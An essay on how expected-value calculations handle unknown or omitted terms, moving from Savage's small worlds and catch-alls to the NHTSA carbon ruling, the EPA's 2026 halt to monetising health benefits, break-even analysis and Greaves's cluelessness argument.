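# Unknown terms in expected-value calculations: leaving them out, setting them to zero, or keeping them uncertain

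## Expected value and the terms a model leaves out

Expected value is a way of scoring an option when nobody can be sure how it will turn out. One lists the outcomes the option could lead to, gives each a value in some common unit and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. For an option A with n possible outcomes,

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

where each v is the value of an outcome and each p its probability under A. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest total. Insurers price policies with sums of this kind, governments compare public projects with them, and many philosophers treat them as the benchmark of rational choice.

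Real expected-value calculations always lack some terms. The person deciding may not know how bad an outcome would be or how likely it is, or may never have thought of it. Decision theorists, economists and philosophers disagree about how to handle these missing terms.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) describes a cook making an omelet, with five good eggs already in the bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and the cook must use it now or waste it. The outcomes below are Savage's. The numbers are illustrative, with one point for each egg eaten and a fifth of a point off for washing a saucer.

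| Option | Egg good (probability 0.9) | Egg rotten (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet: 6 | no omelet: 0 | 5.4 |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 5.8 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted: 5 | five-egg omelet: 5 | 5.0 |

The saucer wins, by 0.3 over the bowl and by 0.7 over the bin.

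### Only differences count

The omelet also needs butter, which the table omits. This doesn't affect the ranking if the cook uses the same butter whatever happens to the sixth egg, because its cost then lowers all three totals by the same amount. More generally, in Savage's theory a person prefers one act to another exactly when the expected value of the difference between them is positive, so any term the two acts share cancels out.

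Whether an effect drops out depends on which options are being compared. In Savage's other example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. The possibility that he will fall ill and need cash counts against buying either car, so it matters a good deal to whether he buys one. It makes little or no difference to the choice between the sedan and the convertible, because either would leave him with a thousand dollars less. The convertible's fragility does not drop out of that choice, because it affects only one of the options.

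It helps to have letters for this. Let D be the full difference in expected value between options A and B, counting everything. Let M, the modelled difference, be how much better A is on the terms in the calculation, and let R, the residual term, be the difference that comes from everything else. Then

D = M + R.

The equation holds by definition, because R is whatever one would have to add to M to get the right answer, including corrections to terms already on the list.

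Suppose M = 10 in favour of A and nobody knows R. A is better whenever R is above −10. If R is −4, A is better by 6; if R is −25, B is better by 15. R depends on the difference between the unlisted effects under A and under B, however large those effects are. If they are worth 1,000 under each option, R = 0 and A is better by 10. If they are worth 1,000 under A and 1,030 under B, R = −30 and B is better by 20, although the two sums differ by only 3 per cent.

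R can also have the same sign as M. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative. Coal's effect on the climate played no part in the decision. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the choice was arguably still right, and that the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

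### Four ways for a term to be unknown

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a much simplified version of a case from Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep uprooting it by hand. Her decision table has two columns, "the moth eats the pear" and "the moth does not", and it can be missing a term in several ways.

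She may know exactly what success would look like and still have no figure for the value of a landscape free of cactus.

Or she may know the value but not the probability. Steele and Stefánsson give her a confidence of 0.9 that the moth will eat the pear, but without feeding trials she might have no better reason for 0.9 than for 0.5. Such a probability can by itself determine which option is better. In the omelet table, breaking the egg into the saucer is better than breaking it straight into the bowl only if the probability of a good egg is below 0.96.

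She may also have thought of an outcome only in broad terms. For example, she might add the line "effects on other wildlife", which covers both a future in which native birds get a new source of food and one in which a native plant disappears. Until she distinguishes these futures, she has nothing definite to value.

Finally, an outcome may not have occurred to her at all. In the example, she never considers that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants. (The real moth did wipe out the cactus, but Steele and Stefánsson note that other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly.)

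The last two conditions, not having conceived of a possibility and having conceived of it too coarsely to evaluate it, are usually called unawareness. Definitions vary in strictness. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) reports that economists call a person unaware of an event when the states in that person's own picture of the world cannot describe it. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision immediately, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Their definition of unawareness therefore covers simple absent-mindedness as well as the lack of a concept that science has yet to produce.

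They also distinguish two ways of becoming more aware, using the example of a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat. She starts with two possibilities, that her rent goes up and that it does not. Then she realises that her landlord might sell, which she had not conceived of before, so she adds a column to her table. They call this expansion. Later she hears that interest rates may rise. That is compatible with everything she has listed, but her entries for buying are now too coarse, so she splits them into finer ones. They call this refinement.

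### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage knew that nobody could apply his theory to everything at once. Taken to the limit, it gives a person a single decision, how to live, with every contingency thought through in advance. He called the world of that decision, described with no relevant detail missing, the grand world. He thought planning on that scale "utterly ridiculous", and added that people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible states of the world. One egg, good or rotten, gives two states, a dozen eggs give 2¹², or 4,096, and forty such questions give more than a trillion.

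People make the calculation manageable by doing it in a simplified version of the problem, called a small world. Savage's small worlds simplify by ignoring distinctions between states, not by removing possibilities. Suppose a dozen eggs include one brown one, and the cook cares only about that egg. "The brown egg is rotten" then describes the cook's small world completely, though it covers 2,048 states of the dozen, since each of the other 11 eggs may be good or rotten. Savage allowed that one might also drop states one regards as virtually impossible, but one must have thought of a state to drop it. His definition therefore fits outcomes that were considered only coarsely much better than those nobody thought of.

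Even an outcome that looks definite in a small world leaves some things uncertain. "Jones owns the convertible" looks like a final result, but how good it is depends on whether he gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for, and on whether high inflation makes him glad to have put his money into a car. Any value assigned to it is an average over all those futures, even if nobody has calculated the average. Every calculation short enough to finish includes outcomes like this, so every usable model is a small world.

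Consistency does not guarantee that a small world matches the grand one. Suppose that Jones, thinking everything through, would give his holiday a probability of one half, and that the convertible is worth 3 to him if the holiday happens and 1 if it does not. A ticket that wins the car if he gets the holiday is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him, and a ticket that wins it if he does not is worth 0.5. An observer who took the car for a prize of fixed value would infer from these figures that Jones thinks the holiday has a probability of 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. Savage's general formula for the distorted probability Q of an event B is

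Q(B) = E(h − g | B) × P(B) / E(h − g),

where P is the grand-world probability, E the expected value under P, and h and g are two prizes, the first better than the second. Q equals P only if the advantage of h over g is the same, on average, whether or not B happens. Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all his rules of consistent preference while this condition fails. He thought the risk of being fooled in practice was remote, but he admitted that he had no workable test for it.

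Savage also had no rule for choosing small worlds, which he said was a matter of judgement and experience. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) records the common complaint that his system presupposes an exhaustive list of events, and notes that Savage himself called this assumption "preposterous". Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage deliberately confined the theory to small worlds, and blames economists for later treating it as the rational way to make any decision.

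A more practical disagreement is whether enlarging a small world can change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) attributes to Savage an ideal in which a model already implicitly includes every consideration it leaves unstated, so stating one never changes the decision. For this ideal reasoner, the values already contain R, and M equals D. The paper rejects the ideal as a description of actual deliberation. It takes for granted that further considerations change choices, and recommends enlarging the model over time.

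### The catch-all

A modeller can add a catch-all to an incomplete list of possibilities, which is the proposition that something not on the list happens. Steele and Stefánsson add one to their tenant's table as a column headed "???", with "Rent & ???" and "Buy & ???" in the cells. The probabilities can then add up to 1 even though the model doesn't specify every possibility. When the tenant realises that the landlord might sell, that possibility is split off from "???", so what had looked like an expansion of the list is a refinement of the catch-all.

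Let c be the probability of the catch-all column, the same under both options, and let d be the average advantage of A over B if it comes true. If the probabilities in M add up to 1 − c, the catch-all adds c × d to R. With c = 0.05 and d = −200, it adds −10, which cancels a modelled lead of 10. Estimating c is a separate problem, and d is an average over situations nobody has described. The catch-all is only part of R. A rise in interest rates, for example, can happen together with a rise in rent, so it belongs in the columns the tenant has already drawn, not under "???".

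Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering "everything else" is well defined. To grasp it, a person would seem to need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract her own list, and she has no access to such a set. They do accept a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for the possibilities she suspects she has left out but cannot specify, and which doesn't require the complete set.

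### Three treatments and a tradeoff

Someone who has M = 10 and does not know R has three options. They can leave R out and report M alone. They can set R to zero, which means asserting that the unlisted effects make no difference between A and B, so D is 10. Or they can keep R uncertain and write D = 10 + R, with a probability distribution for R, a range, or a set of probability functions if no single one seems right.

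Leaving R out and setting it to zero both give 10, but they can reflect different states of mind. A roulette example from Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde's *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* shows the difference. European wheels have a single zero, while American wheels also have a 00 pocket. A player who knows only the European game never thinks of 00. Another player knows both games but believes the wheel in front of her is European, so she rules 00 out. Neither allows for 00 in her bets, but only the second has made a judgement about it, which she could revise after a closer look at the wheel.

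A longer list leaves less for R to cover, but it takes more work. The conservationist's table has two columns. If she also asks whether there will be a drought and whether the moth will become a pest, it has eight, and each further yes-or-no question doubles the number again. Binmore says that people with limited computing capacity instead explore the events they think likely in more depth than those they think barely possible, and think again when something surprising happens. He remarks that nobody would say Newton should have considered the possibility that speeds close to that of light do not simply add. The conservationist cannot finish a table that includes every question, but the two-column table she can finish leaves out the moth becoming a pest, which could be the outcome that decides whether she should release it.

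## Omitting a term, setting it to zero, and rescaling the rest

If a person simply picks the option with the higher total, leaving a term out of the calculation has the same effect as giving it a particular value. Similarly, a roulette player who has never heard of the 00 pocket places the same bets as one who has ruled it out. The value an omitted term effectively takes depends on where it belongs in the calculation.

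### The number behind a gap

Omitting a term from a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero. If D = M + R, ranking the options by M alone gives the same ranking as setting R = 0.

Leaving a factor out of a product is the same as setting it to one. Suppose a health service estimates the good a vaccination drive will do by multiplying the number of people it invites, the share who come, and the benefit per vaccination. It invites 1,000 people, each vaccination is worth 20, and nobody knows the share. Leaving the share out gives 20,000, as if everyone came. If 40 per cent come, the answer is 8,000. Setting the share to zero would make the whole estimate zero, so it is a much more drastic step in a product than in a sum.

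Leaving a probability out of a product has the same effect as setting it to one. If a plan depends on five independent steps, each with a 0.9 chance of working, it succeeds about 59 per cent of the time. An analyst who leaves these probabilities out assumes that the plan always succeeds. Since no probability is greater than one, this kind of omission can only exaggerate the result.

Rescaling is a third case, and it comes up when there is a catch-all. Let c be the probability of the catch-all, so that the listed outcomes have probabilities adding up to 1 − c. An analyst may drop the catch-all and divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − c, which makes them add up to 1 again. Let m be the average value of the listed outcomes after that step, and let x be the average value of whatever the catch-all covers. The full expected value is (1 − c)m + cx, while the rescaled calculation gives m. The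 two agree when

(1 − c)m + cx = m,

and for any c above zero that means x = m. Rescaling therefore assumes that the things nobody listed will turn out, on average, exactly as well as the things on the list.

### Zero depends on the baseline

Rescaling the remaining probabilities, rather than setting the unknown term to zero, can change which option has the higher expected value. For example, option A has a 0.9 probability of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.1 probability of the catch-all, while option B has a 0.6 probability of an outcome worth 12 and a 0.4 probability of the catch-all.

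| Treatment of the catch-all | A | B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 9 | 7.2 | A |
| Drop it and rescale | 10 | 12 | B |
| Subtract 20 from every listed value, then count it as zero | −9 | −4.8 | B |
| Subtract 20 from every listed value, then rescale | −10 | −8 | B |

The first two rows give different results because the catch-all has a different value in each. Setting it to zero gives it the same value under both options, while rescaling gives it a value of 10 under A and 12 under B.

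In the third row, the analyst has subtracted 20 from every listed value but left the catch-all at zero. Subtracting 20 from the catch-all as well would not change how the options rank. But zero on the new scale is 20 on the old one, so an unlisted outcome that used to be worse than anything on the list is now better than anything on it. B gains the most because it has four times A's chance of an unlisted outcome.

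Adding k to every listed value changes A's lead over B by k times the difference between their listed probabilities. Here A leads by 1.8 + 0.3k, so the lead disappears at k = −6. The baseline can affect the ranking only when one option gives the catch-all more probability than the other does, as new and untried options usually do.

The choice of baseline is often arbitrary. A hospital with 100 patients could score an outcome by the number who survive or by the negative of the number who die. The two scales always differ by 100, so they rank fully described options identically. But setting an unknown outcome to zero amounts to assuming that every patient dies if the hospital uses the first scale, and that every patient survives if it uses the second.

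Zero has no definite meaning until someone sets a baseline, and then it is a claim that can be false. Government analysts usually measure from what would happen if the government took no action, so an empty cell in their tables amounts to a claim that the policy has no effect on that item.

Rescaling avoids the baseline problem, since B wins by 2 before and after the subtraction, but it ignores the probability of the catch-all. An option with a 0.01 probability of an outcome worth 12 and a 0.99 probability of something nobody has described would also score 12. If unlisted outcomes are mostly accidents, rescaling leaves out the main reason to avoid B.

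A more useful approach is to calculate what the catch-all would have to be worth for the choice to change. If x is its average value under either option, A scores 9 + 0.1x and B scores 7.2 + 0.4x, so the two are equal at x = 6. A is better if unlisted outcomes are worth less than 6 on average, and B is better if they are worth more. The baseline doesn't affect this result, because subtracting 20 from every value also lowers the threshold by 20, to −14.

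### "No value" in court

In 2008, American judges had to decide whether giving an effect no value is different from giving it a value of zero. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel-economy standards for vehicles, had issued new ones in 2006 for light trucks, a class that includes many SUVs, minivans and pickups. To set them, it modeled adding fuel-saving technology to each manufacturer's planned fleet until the next improvement would cost as much as it was worth. It counted the value of saving fuel, avoiding several kinds of pollution and increasing energy security. It left out the benefit of lower carbon dioxide emissions, which it called too uncertain to value because published estimates varied widely.

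Eleven states, the District of Columbia, New York City and four public-interest groups challenged the rule in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the omission arbitrary and capricious, the legal standard for overturning an agency's decision, and sent the rule back with instructions to include a monetary value for carbon.

Judge Betty Fletcher accepted that the record contained a range of values, but wrote that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". NHTSA's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon. NHTSA insisted that it had placed no value on the reductions, rather than a value of zero. "We fail to see the difference," the court replied. It pointed out that NHTSA claimed to have set the 2011 standard by adding up monetised net benefits, yet had not included the carbon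 benefit anywhere in the analysis, in figures or in words. The court was right about the arithmetic, because when an agency chooses a standard by summing net benefits, omitting a term gives the same total as setting it to zero.

The judges had other reasons. NHTSA had put money values on other uncertain things, including noise, congestion and crashes. It had not explained why it considered the range of estimates too wide, even though several commenters and a National Academy of Sciences committee had all recommended $50 per ton of carbon. It also argued that if it counted carbon, it would have to count the safety cost of lighter vehicles, and that the two would balance out. The court found no evidence for that claim.

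How much the missing term mattered depends on which estimate one uses. NHTSA put the benefits its critics wanted it to count at 10 to 22 cents per gallon of petrol saved. It expected the 2011 standard to save 2.8 billion gallons, so the missing benefit comes to between $280 million and $616 million before discounting, compared with the $461 million of net benefits that NHTSA had calculated for that year. The benefit is much smaller at $3 per ton of carbon, the bottom of the range of carbon values. One group that commented on the rule equated $50 per ton with about 15 cents a gallon, which makes $3 per ton a little under one cent, or roughly $25 million in total. That is "not zero", but it is only about 5 per cent of the net benefits NHTSA had calculated.

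Even a number this small affects a decision like NHTSA's, because NHTSA was choosing a point on a continuous scale, where one more improvement stops being worth its cost. Any extra benefit per gallon moves that point towards a stricter standard, and a larger benefit moves it further. In a choice between two options, a missing benefit matters only if it is large enough to reverse the ranking. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that a value of $50 per ton could raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon on average. The standards as issued rose by only 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011.

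The Ninth Circuit did not hold that agencies must put a number on everything. In a 1992 case, it had let the Environmental Protection Agency disregard the air-quality benefits of recycling when the agency approved a waste incinerator. The challengers in that case had produced "no hard evidence" that recycling would cut pollution from a plant that already had modern controls. The court distinguished that case from NHTSA's, in which the challengers had produced peer-reviewed estimates with ranges that all began above zero.

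### The EPA stops monetising

In 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy much like NHTSA's, but on a larger scale. For decades it had estimated the dollar value of the health benefits from its air-pollution rules. Most of that value came from reducing ozone and fine particulate matter (PM2.5), particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. To make such an estimate, analysts start with the tons of pollution a rule prevents, then calculate how much cleaner the air will be, how many illnesses and early deaths that avoids, and what people would pay to avoid them.

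The last step relies on the value of a statistical life. If people will pay $10 on average to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 such people will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so that value is $1 million.

The EPA announced the change in an analysis that accompanied new limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) from gas turbines, which generate electricity or drive machinery. The EPA released it on 12 January, according to *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. NOx helps to form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). The policy covers more than turbines. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency says that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" and will keep reporting emissions in tons until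 it is confident enough in its models to put a monetary value on them.

The EPA argues that the earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". It lists uncertainties in the relationship between exposure and illness, in the dollar value of an avoided death, and in the assumption that harm continues in a straight line down to very low concentrations. It objects most to a shortcut called benefit per ton, which multiplies the tons avoided by an average value. A ton of NOx emitted upwind of a city does more harm than a ton emitted in a desert, but a national average gives both the same value. The agency adds that the uncertainty grows as the air gets cleaner, because the evidence on low concentrations is harder to interpret.

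The objection to benefit per ton has some merit here. EPA did put dollar values on the NOx reductions in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), written for the proposed version of the same rule. It had no per-ton values for turbines as a sector, so it used those for other sources, such as industrial boilers.

Critics read the change as setting the value of health to zero. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt professor who helped develop the government's methods for valuing health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented", according to the news site Carrier Management. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, says the EPA will now ignore the value of lives saved. EPA spokeswoman Brigit Hirsch rejected this reading: "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact."

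Her reply is better than NHTSA's was. The EPA's analysis includes the tons of NOx and a description of the illnesses and early deaths associated with them, whereas NHTSA's did not include carbon in any form. An official who reads the EPA's analysis can weigh the health effects against the costs. Omitting a term is equivalent to setting it to zero only for someone who chooses by the total. But even if the official never writes down a number, approving a rule that costs $3 million implies that the health benefits are worth at least $3 million, and rejecting it implies that they are worth no more than that.

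In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Resources for the Future, a research institute whose economists have worked on these methods for years, disputes the agency's premise that the old figures hid their uncertainty. The EPA's software produces a spread of values for each health effect as well as a central estimate. Where two major studies of fine particles and mortality disagreed, the agency published a result from each and warned readers not to average them. The institute also denies that pollution below the legal limit is harmless or nearly so. Expert panels have repeatedly found no safe threshold for fine particles, and some recent studies suggest that each additional unit does more harm at low concentrations than at high ones.

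Even if the EPA were right about the old figures, its argument would support publishing ranges rather than omitting the dollar value. It complains that the agency published point estimates "instead of just ranges or only quantifying emissions". A range would avoid false precision and still let readers see whether the benefits were likely to be thousands of dollars or billions. Leaving the value blank gives readers less information than either a range or a point estimate.

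The costs are uncertain too. Resources for the Future notes that the EPA devotes about six lines to the uncertainty of its cost estimates, and mentions only the possibility that the true costs are lower. This criticism is slightly unfair, because in an earlier chapter the EPA acknowledges that its turbine data may be unrepresentative and calls this "potentially a notable source of uncertainty". Still, the EPA used rough estimates for missing costs while leaving missing benefits unquantified, which is a large difference in treatment. It had no figures for the cost of advanced combustion controls on smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different, more expensive technology and said that the result was probably too high. It did not know how many operators would take advantage of a new, looser limit, so it assumed two to four turbines every five years. The EPA reported the resulting costs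 to three significant figures, even though they were based on these rough guesses.

The rule, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January and took effect on 16 March. The EPA corrected technical and typographical errors in it in mid-2026. The 2008 ruling concerned another agency acting under another statute, so it does not decide whether the new policy is lawful.

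### How large would the missing benefit have to be?

Break-even analysis finds the value of the missing term, R, at which the choice would change, which is −M. If a policy's known costs exceed its known benefits by $10 million, the unknown benefits must be worth at least $10 million to justify it. Judging whether they are worth that much is often much easier than estimating their value. The threshold of 6 for the catch-all in the example above is a break-even value.

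Sometimes the answer is obvious even if an estimate is far off. When the EPA tightened its national standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated benefits of up to $77 for every dollar of cost. Benefits at that level would still cover the costs if the agency had overestimated them by a factor of 70.

The turbine rule is a harder case, partly because its cost depends on what it is compared with. The EPA expects the rule overall to save industry between $1.0 million and $12.4 million a year, depending on the discount rate (the rate at which future dollars count for less than present ones) and on how many operators use the looser limit. Compared with doing nothing, the rule needs no health benefit to justify it. But it has two parts with opposite effects on NOx. It tightens the limits on some turbines, which reduces NOx and costs $2.6 million to $2.8 million a year. It also loosens the limit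 for large, efficient turbines that run less than half the time, which increases NOx and saves fuel. A regulator could adopt either part without the other, so each needs its own break-even value.

Between 2027 and 2032, the tighter limits cost $23.3 million before discounting and prevent 1,752 tons of NOx, which is about $13,300 per ton. If preventing a ton of NOx is worth more than that, the benefits of the tighter limits exceed their cost by 2032.

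That figure is too high, because it includes the full price of equipment bought as late as 2032 but only the few years of cleaner air before the analysis period ends. Elsewhere the EPA assumes that such equipment lasts 30 years. The equipment for each year's new turbines costs about $2.55 million to buy and $0.6 million a year to run, and it cuts NOx emissions by roughly 115 tons a year. Over 30 years, the running costs come to about $5,400 per ton. Buying the equipment adds $1,100 per ton at a 3 per cent discount rate, or $1,800 at 7 per cent.

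The looser limit, by contrast, saves money but increases NOx emissions. In the EPA's lower case, each year's new turbines save fuel worth $14.3 million over their lifetimes, at a 3 per cent discount rate, but cost $3.9 million more to build. They also emit 47 more tons of NOx in every year of operation. The net saving of $10.4 million is worthwhile only if the extra NOx does less damage than that. Discounting the tons at the same rate as the dollars gives a break-even value of about $11,300 per ton.

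| Part of the rule | Worth adopting if a ton of NOx does | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits, counted to 2032 | more harm than | $13,500 | $13,800 |
| Tighter limits, counted over 30 years | more harm than | $6,500 | $7,200 |
| Looser limit, counted over 30 years | less harm than | $11,300 | $8,800 |

These figures follow from the EPA's tables if each turbine's emissions stay constant and a ton does the same harm every year. They don't account for the ammonia released by the catalytic equipment that removes NOx, about a tenth of a ton for every ton removed. Ammonia also forms fine particles, so the benefit of removing a ton of NOx has to cover that harm as well as the cost. On the other hand, the agency's stand-in for the cost of smaller turbines probably makes the tighter limits look more expensive than they are.

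Even so, the 30-year figures, unlike the EPA's totals, show how much harm a ton of NOx must do for adopting both parts of the rule to make economic sense. The harm must be between $6,500 and $11,300 at a 3 per cent discount rate, or between $7,200 and $8,800 at 7 per cent. The looser limit is a mistake if the harm is above that range, and the tighter limits are a mistake if it is below. If the agency had valued the harm at zero, it would have had no economic reason to tighten anything.

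This supports Hirsch's reply, because the rule the EPA adopted does not fit a zero value for health. It also counts against leaving the number out, because the economic case for the rule depends on where the harm from a ton of NOx falls within a fairly narrow band, and readers cannot tell this from the agency's analysis. The Clean Air Act may explain part of this. Under the Act, the EPA must base such limits on the best system of emission reduction that has proved workable, taking cost into account, so it did not have to choose the limits with the greatest net benefit.

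Comparing against a different alternative would give different thresholds. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*, the final rule cuts NOx by much less than the 2024 proposal would have. Choosing between those two versions would mean weighing many more tons of pollution, and the break-even value would depend on the stricter version's extra cost.

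Break-even analysis works best when there is one unknown quantity. If the catch-all in the earlier example is worth x under A and a different amount, y, under B, the options tie whenever 0.4y − 0.1x = 1.8. The pairs that satisfy this equation form a line, and one has to judge which side of it the true pair lies on. One also needs some idea of what the missing term might be worth. A threshold of $11,300 doesn't help a person who cannot say whether a ton of NOx does $10 of harm or $1 million.

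### Whether to put in a rough guess

When break-even analysis doesn't settle a decision, one can still enter a rough guess for the unknown term. The case for guessing is that anyone who chooses by the total and omits a term is already treating it as zero, which is often a poor estimate. If a benefit is really worth b, any positive guess less than twice b is closer to the truth than zero. For a benefit worth $10 million, a guess of $1 million or $19 million is more accurate than leaving it out.

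The advantage grows when several terms are missing and all have the same sign. Suppose an analyst leaves out ten benefits, each worth between 1 and 5. The total is then 10 to 50 too low. If the analyst enters 3 for each, the error cannot exceed 20, and it will usually be much smaller because some guesses will be too high and others too low.

Writing a number down also lets other people correct it. NHTSA misread one group's recommendation of $50 per ton of carbon as $50 per ton of carbon dioxide, which made the recommendation look nearly four times as high as it was. The Ninth Circuit could point out the mistake because the number and its unit were on the record.

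The first argument against this is that a closer estimate doesn't always lead to a better choice. Suppose a policy costs 10 and its unknown benefit is really 8, so it isn't worth adopting. An analyst who guesses 15 is off by 7 and approves the policy, while one who leaves the benefit out is off by 8 and correctly rejects it. The choice is correct when the guess and the true benefit fall on the same side of the break-even point, and the risk that they don't is greatest when the two options are close in value.

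In such cases, the guess determines the answer. Commenters sent NHTSA values for carbon that ranged from $3 to $47 per ton of carbon dioxide. An official who can choose any value in a range that wide can often justify a decision he or she already preferred, and the choice will look like the result of a calculation. This is partly what worries the EPA about false precision. Once someone has added a guess to better-founded figures, readers can't tell from the total which part was guesswork. Guesses also add noise, and a person who picks the highest of several noisy totals will tend to pick one that is too high unless the estimates are first adjusted for the noise.

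Most of these objections apply to a single unexplained number. They are much weaker if the analyst enters the guess on its own line, gives a range, and states the value at which the decision would change. Michael Wang, a transport researcher who reviewed NHTSA's model, thought the wide spread of carbon values was not a good reason to leave them out, because the values for other pollutants also varied widely and NHTSA had included those. A rule against rough guesses would be defensible if it applied to every uncertain figure. But NHTSA accepted uncertain values for other benefits and refused one for carbon, while the EPA accepted guesses for costs and refused them for health benefits. Excluding guesses selectively biases the total, however careful the individual figures are.

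The argument for guessing is strongest when people know which direction an effect points in and disagree only about its size, as they did with carbon. But the conservationist deciding whether to release the moth has no published range for her line "effects on other wildlife", and she can't say whether the entry should be positive or negative. If she writes 5, someone else could write −5 with equal justification. She could write zero because the unknown effects are as likely to favour one option as the other, but she would need a reason to believe that they are.

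## The argument that unknown effects cancel out

People often extend the conservationist's possible reason for writing zero to everything a calculation leaves out. In steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody has any evidence about which option R favours.
2. Without such evidence, the expected value of R is zero.
3. The better choice is the option with the higher expected value, counting everything.
4. So one should choose by M.

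The logic is sound, because if R averages zero, then D = M + R averages M. The doubts are about whether the evidence is really missing, and whether missing evidence justifies assuming that R averages zero.

### Balance in fact and balance on average

Some people who say that unknown effects cancel out mean that the good and bad ones will actually balance, leaving R close to zero. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this is almost never true.

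One defence of the idea is that effects fade. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the consequences of an act become trifling after enough time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies with the example of helping an old lady across the road. Both people then reach every later point on their way home at a slightly different time. They delay or hurry others by a few seconds, and some of those others will conceive a child that day. A change of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does, and everything the other child would have done, is part of the difference between helping and walking on. That difference is much larger than the benefit of helping one person cross, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

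The more effects a calculation leaves out, the further from zero their total, R, is likely to be. Suppose that helping has 10,000 further effects, each independent of the rest and equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Most of them offset one another, but the total has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √10,000, or 100, and is within 10 of zero only about 8 per cent of the time. With a million effects, the standard deviation is 1,000. Mathematicians call such a sum a random walk, and Greaves relies on the fact that its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps.

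She concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another. But an act can still have the higher expected value, as long as R is zero on average given what the person knows.

### What choosing by M achieves

Suppose M = 10 in favour of A, and R follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, much like the total of the 10,000 effects above. D then has a mean of 10, so choosing A is right in expectation.

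A is the worse option whenever R is below −10, which is a tenth of a standard deviation below its mean. The probability of this is Φ(−0.1) = 0.46, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Choosing by M therefore picks the worse option about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

To see what it would be worth to learn R before choosing, write R as 100z, where z is a standard normal variable. Someone who knows R still picks A when D is positive, and so gains nothing from the knowledge. When D is negative, she switches to B and avoids a loss of −(10 + 100z). This happens when z is below −0.1. The average saving is

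∫ −(10 + 100z) φ(z) dz, taken over all z below −0.1,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The integral of φ(z) up to −0.1 is Φ(−0.1), and the integral of zφ(z) up to −0.1 is −φ(0.1). The saving is therefore

100 × φ(0.1) − 10 × Φ(−0.1) = 39.7 − 4.6 ≈ 35.

Learning R is worth about 35, three and a half times A's modelled lead of 10. The lead is small because the cases in which A is better add 45 to it, and the cases in which A is worse subtract 35.

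| Standard deviation of R | Chance that A is the worse option | Value of learning R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 46% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 49.6% | 394 |

A is the right choice in every row if one has to choose immediately. But the amount of research worth doing varies greatly between rows. With a standard deviation of 10, a study that costs 1 isn't worth doing, while with 1,000, a perfect study would be worth almost 40 times the modelled lead. The cancellation argument supports picking A today, but people misuse it when they use it to justify stopping research.

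Partial knowledge helps too. Suppose feeding trials could move the conservationist's estimate of R up or down, with a standard deviation of 50 points. The same formula, with 50 in place of 100, puts the value of the trials at about 15. Nobody can run a trial on the descendants of strangers whom the old lady delayed, so nobody in Greaves's example can gain the 35 that full knowledge would be worth.

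### Why no evidence might mean zero

The step from missing evidence to a zero needs its own argument, and Greaves gives one based on pairs of stories. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century who would not otherwise have existed. Walking on might do so instead. There is no more reason to believe one story than the other, so each gets the same probability, p. If the dictator is worth −1,000,000, the two stories together contribute

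p × (−1,000,000) + p × 1,000,000 = 0

to the expected difference between helping and walking on. The result is the same however bad the dictator is. If every unforeseen effect has a counterpart of this kind, the expected value of R is zero (provided that R has an average at all, which some perfectly symmetric distributions do not).

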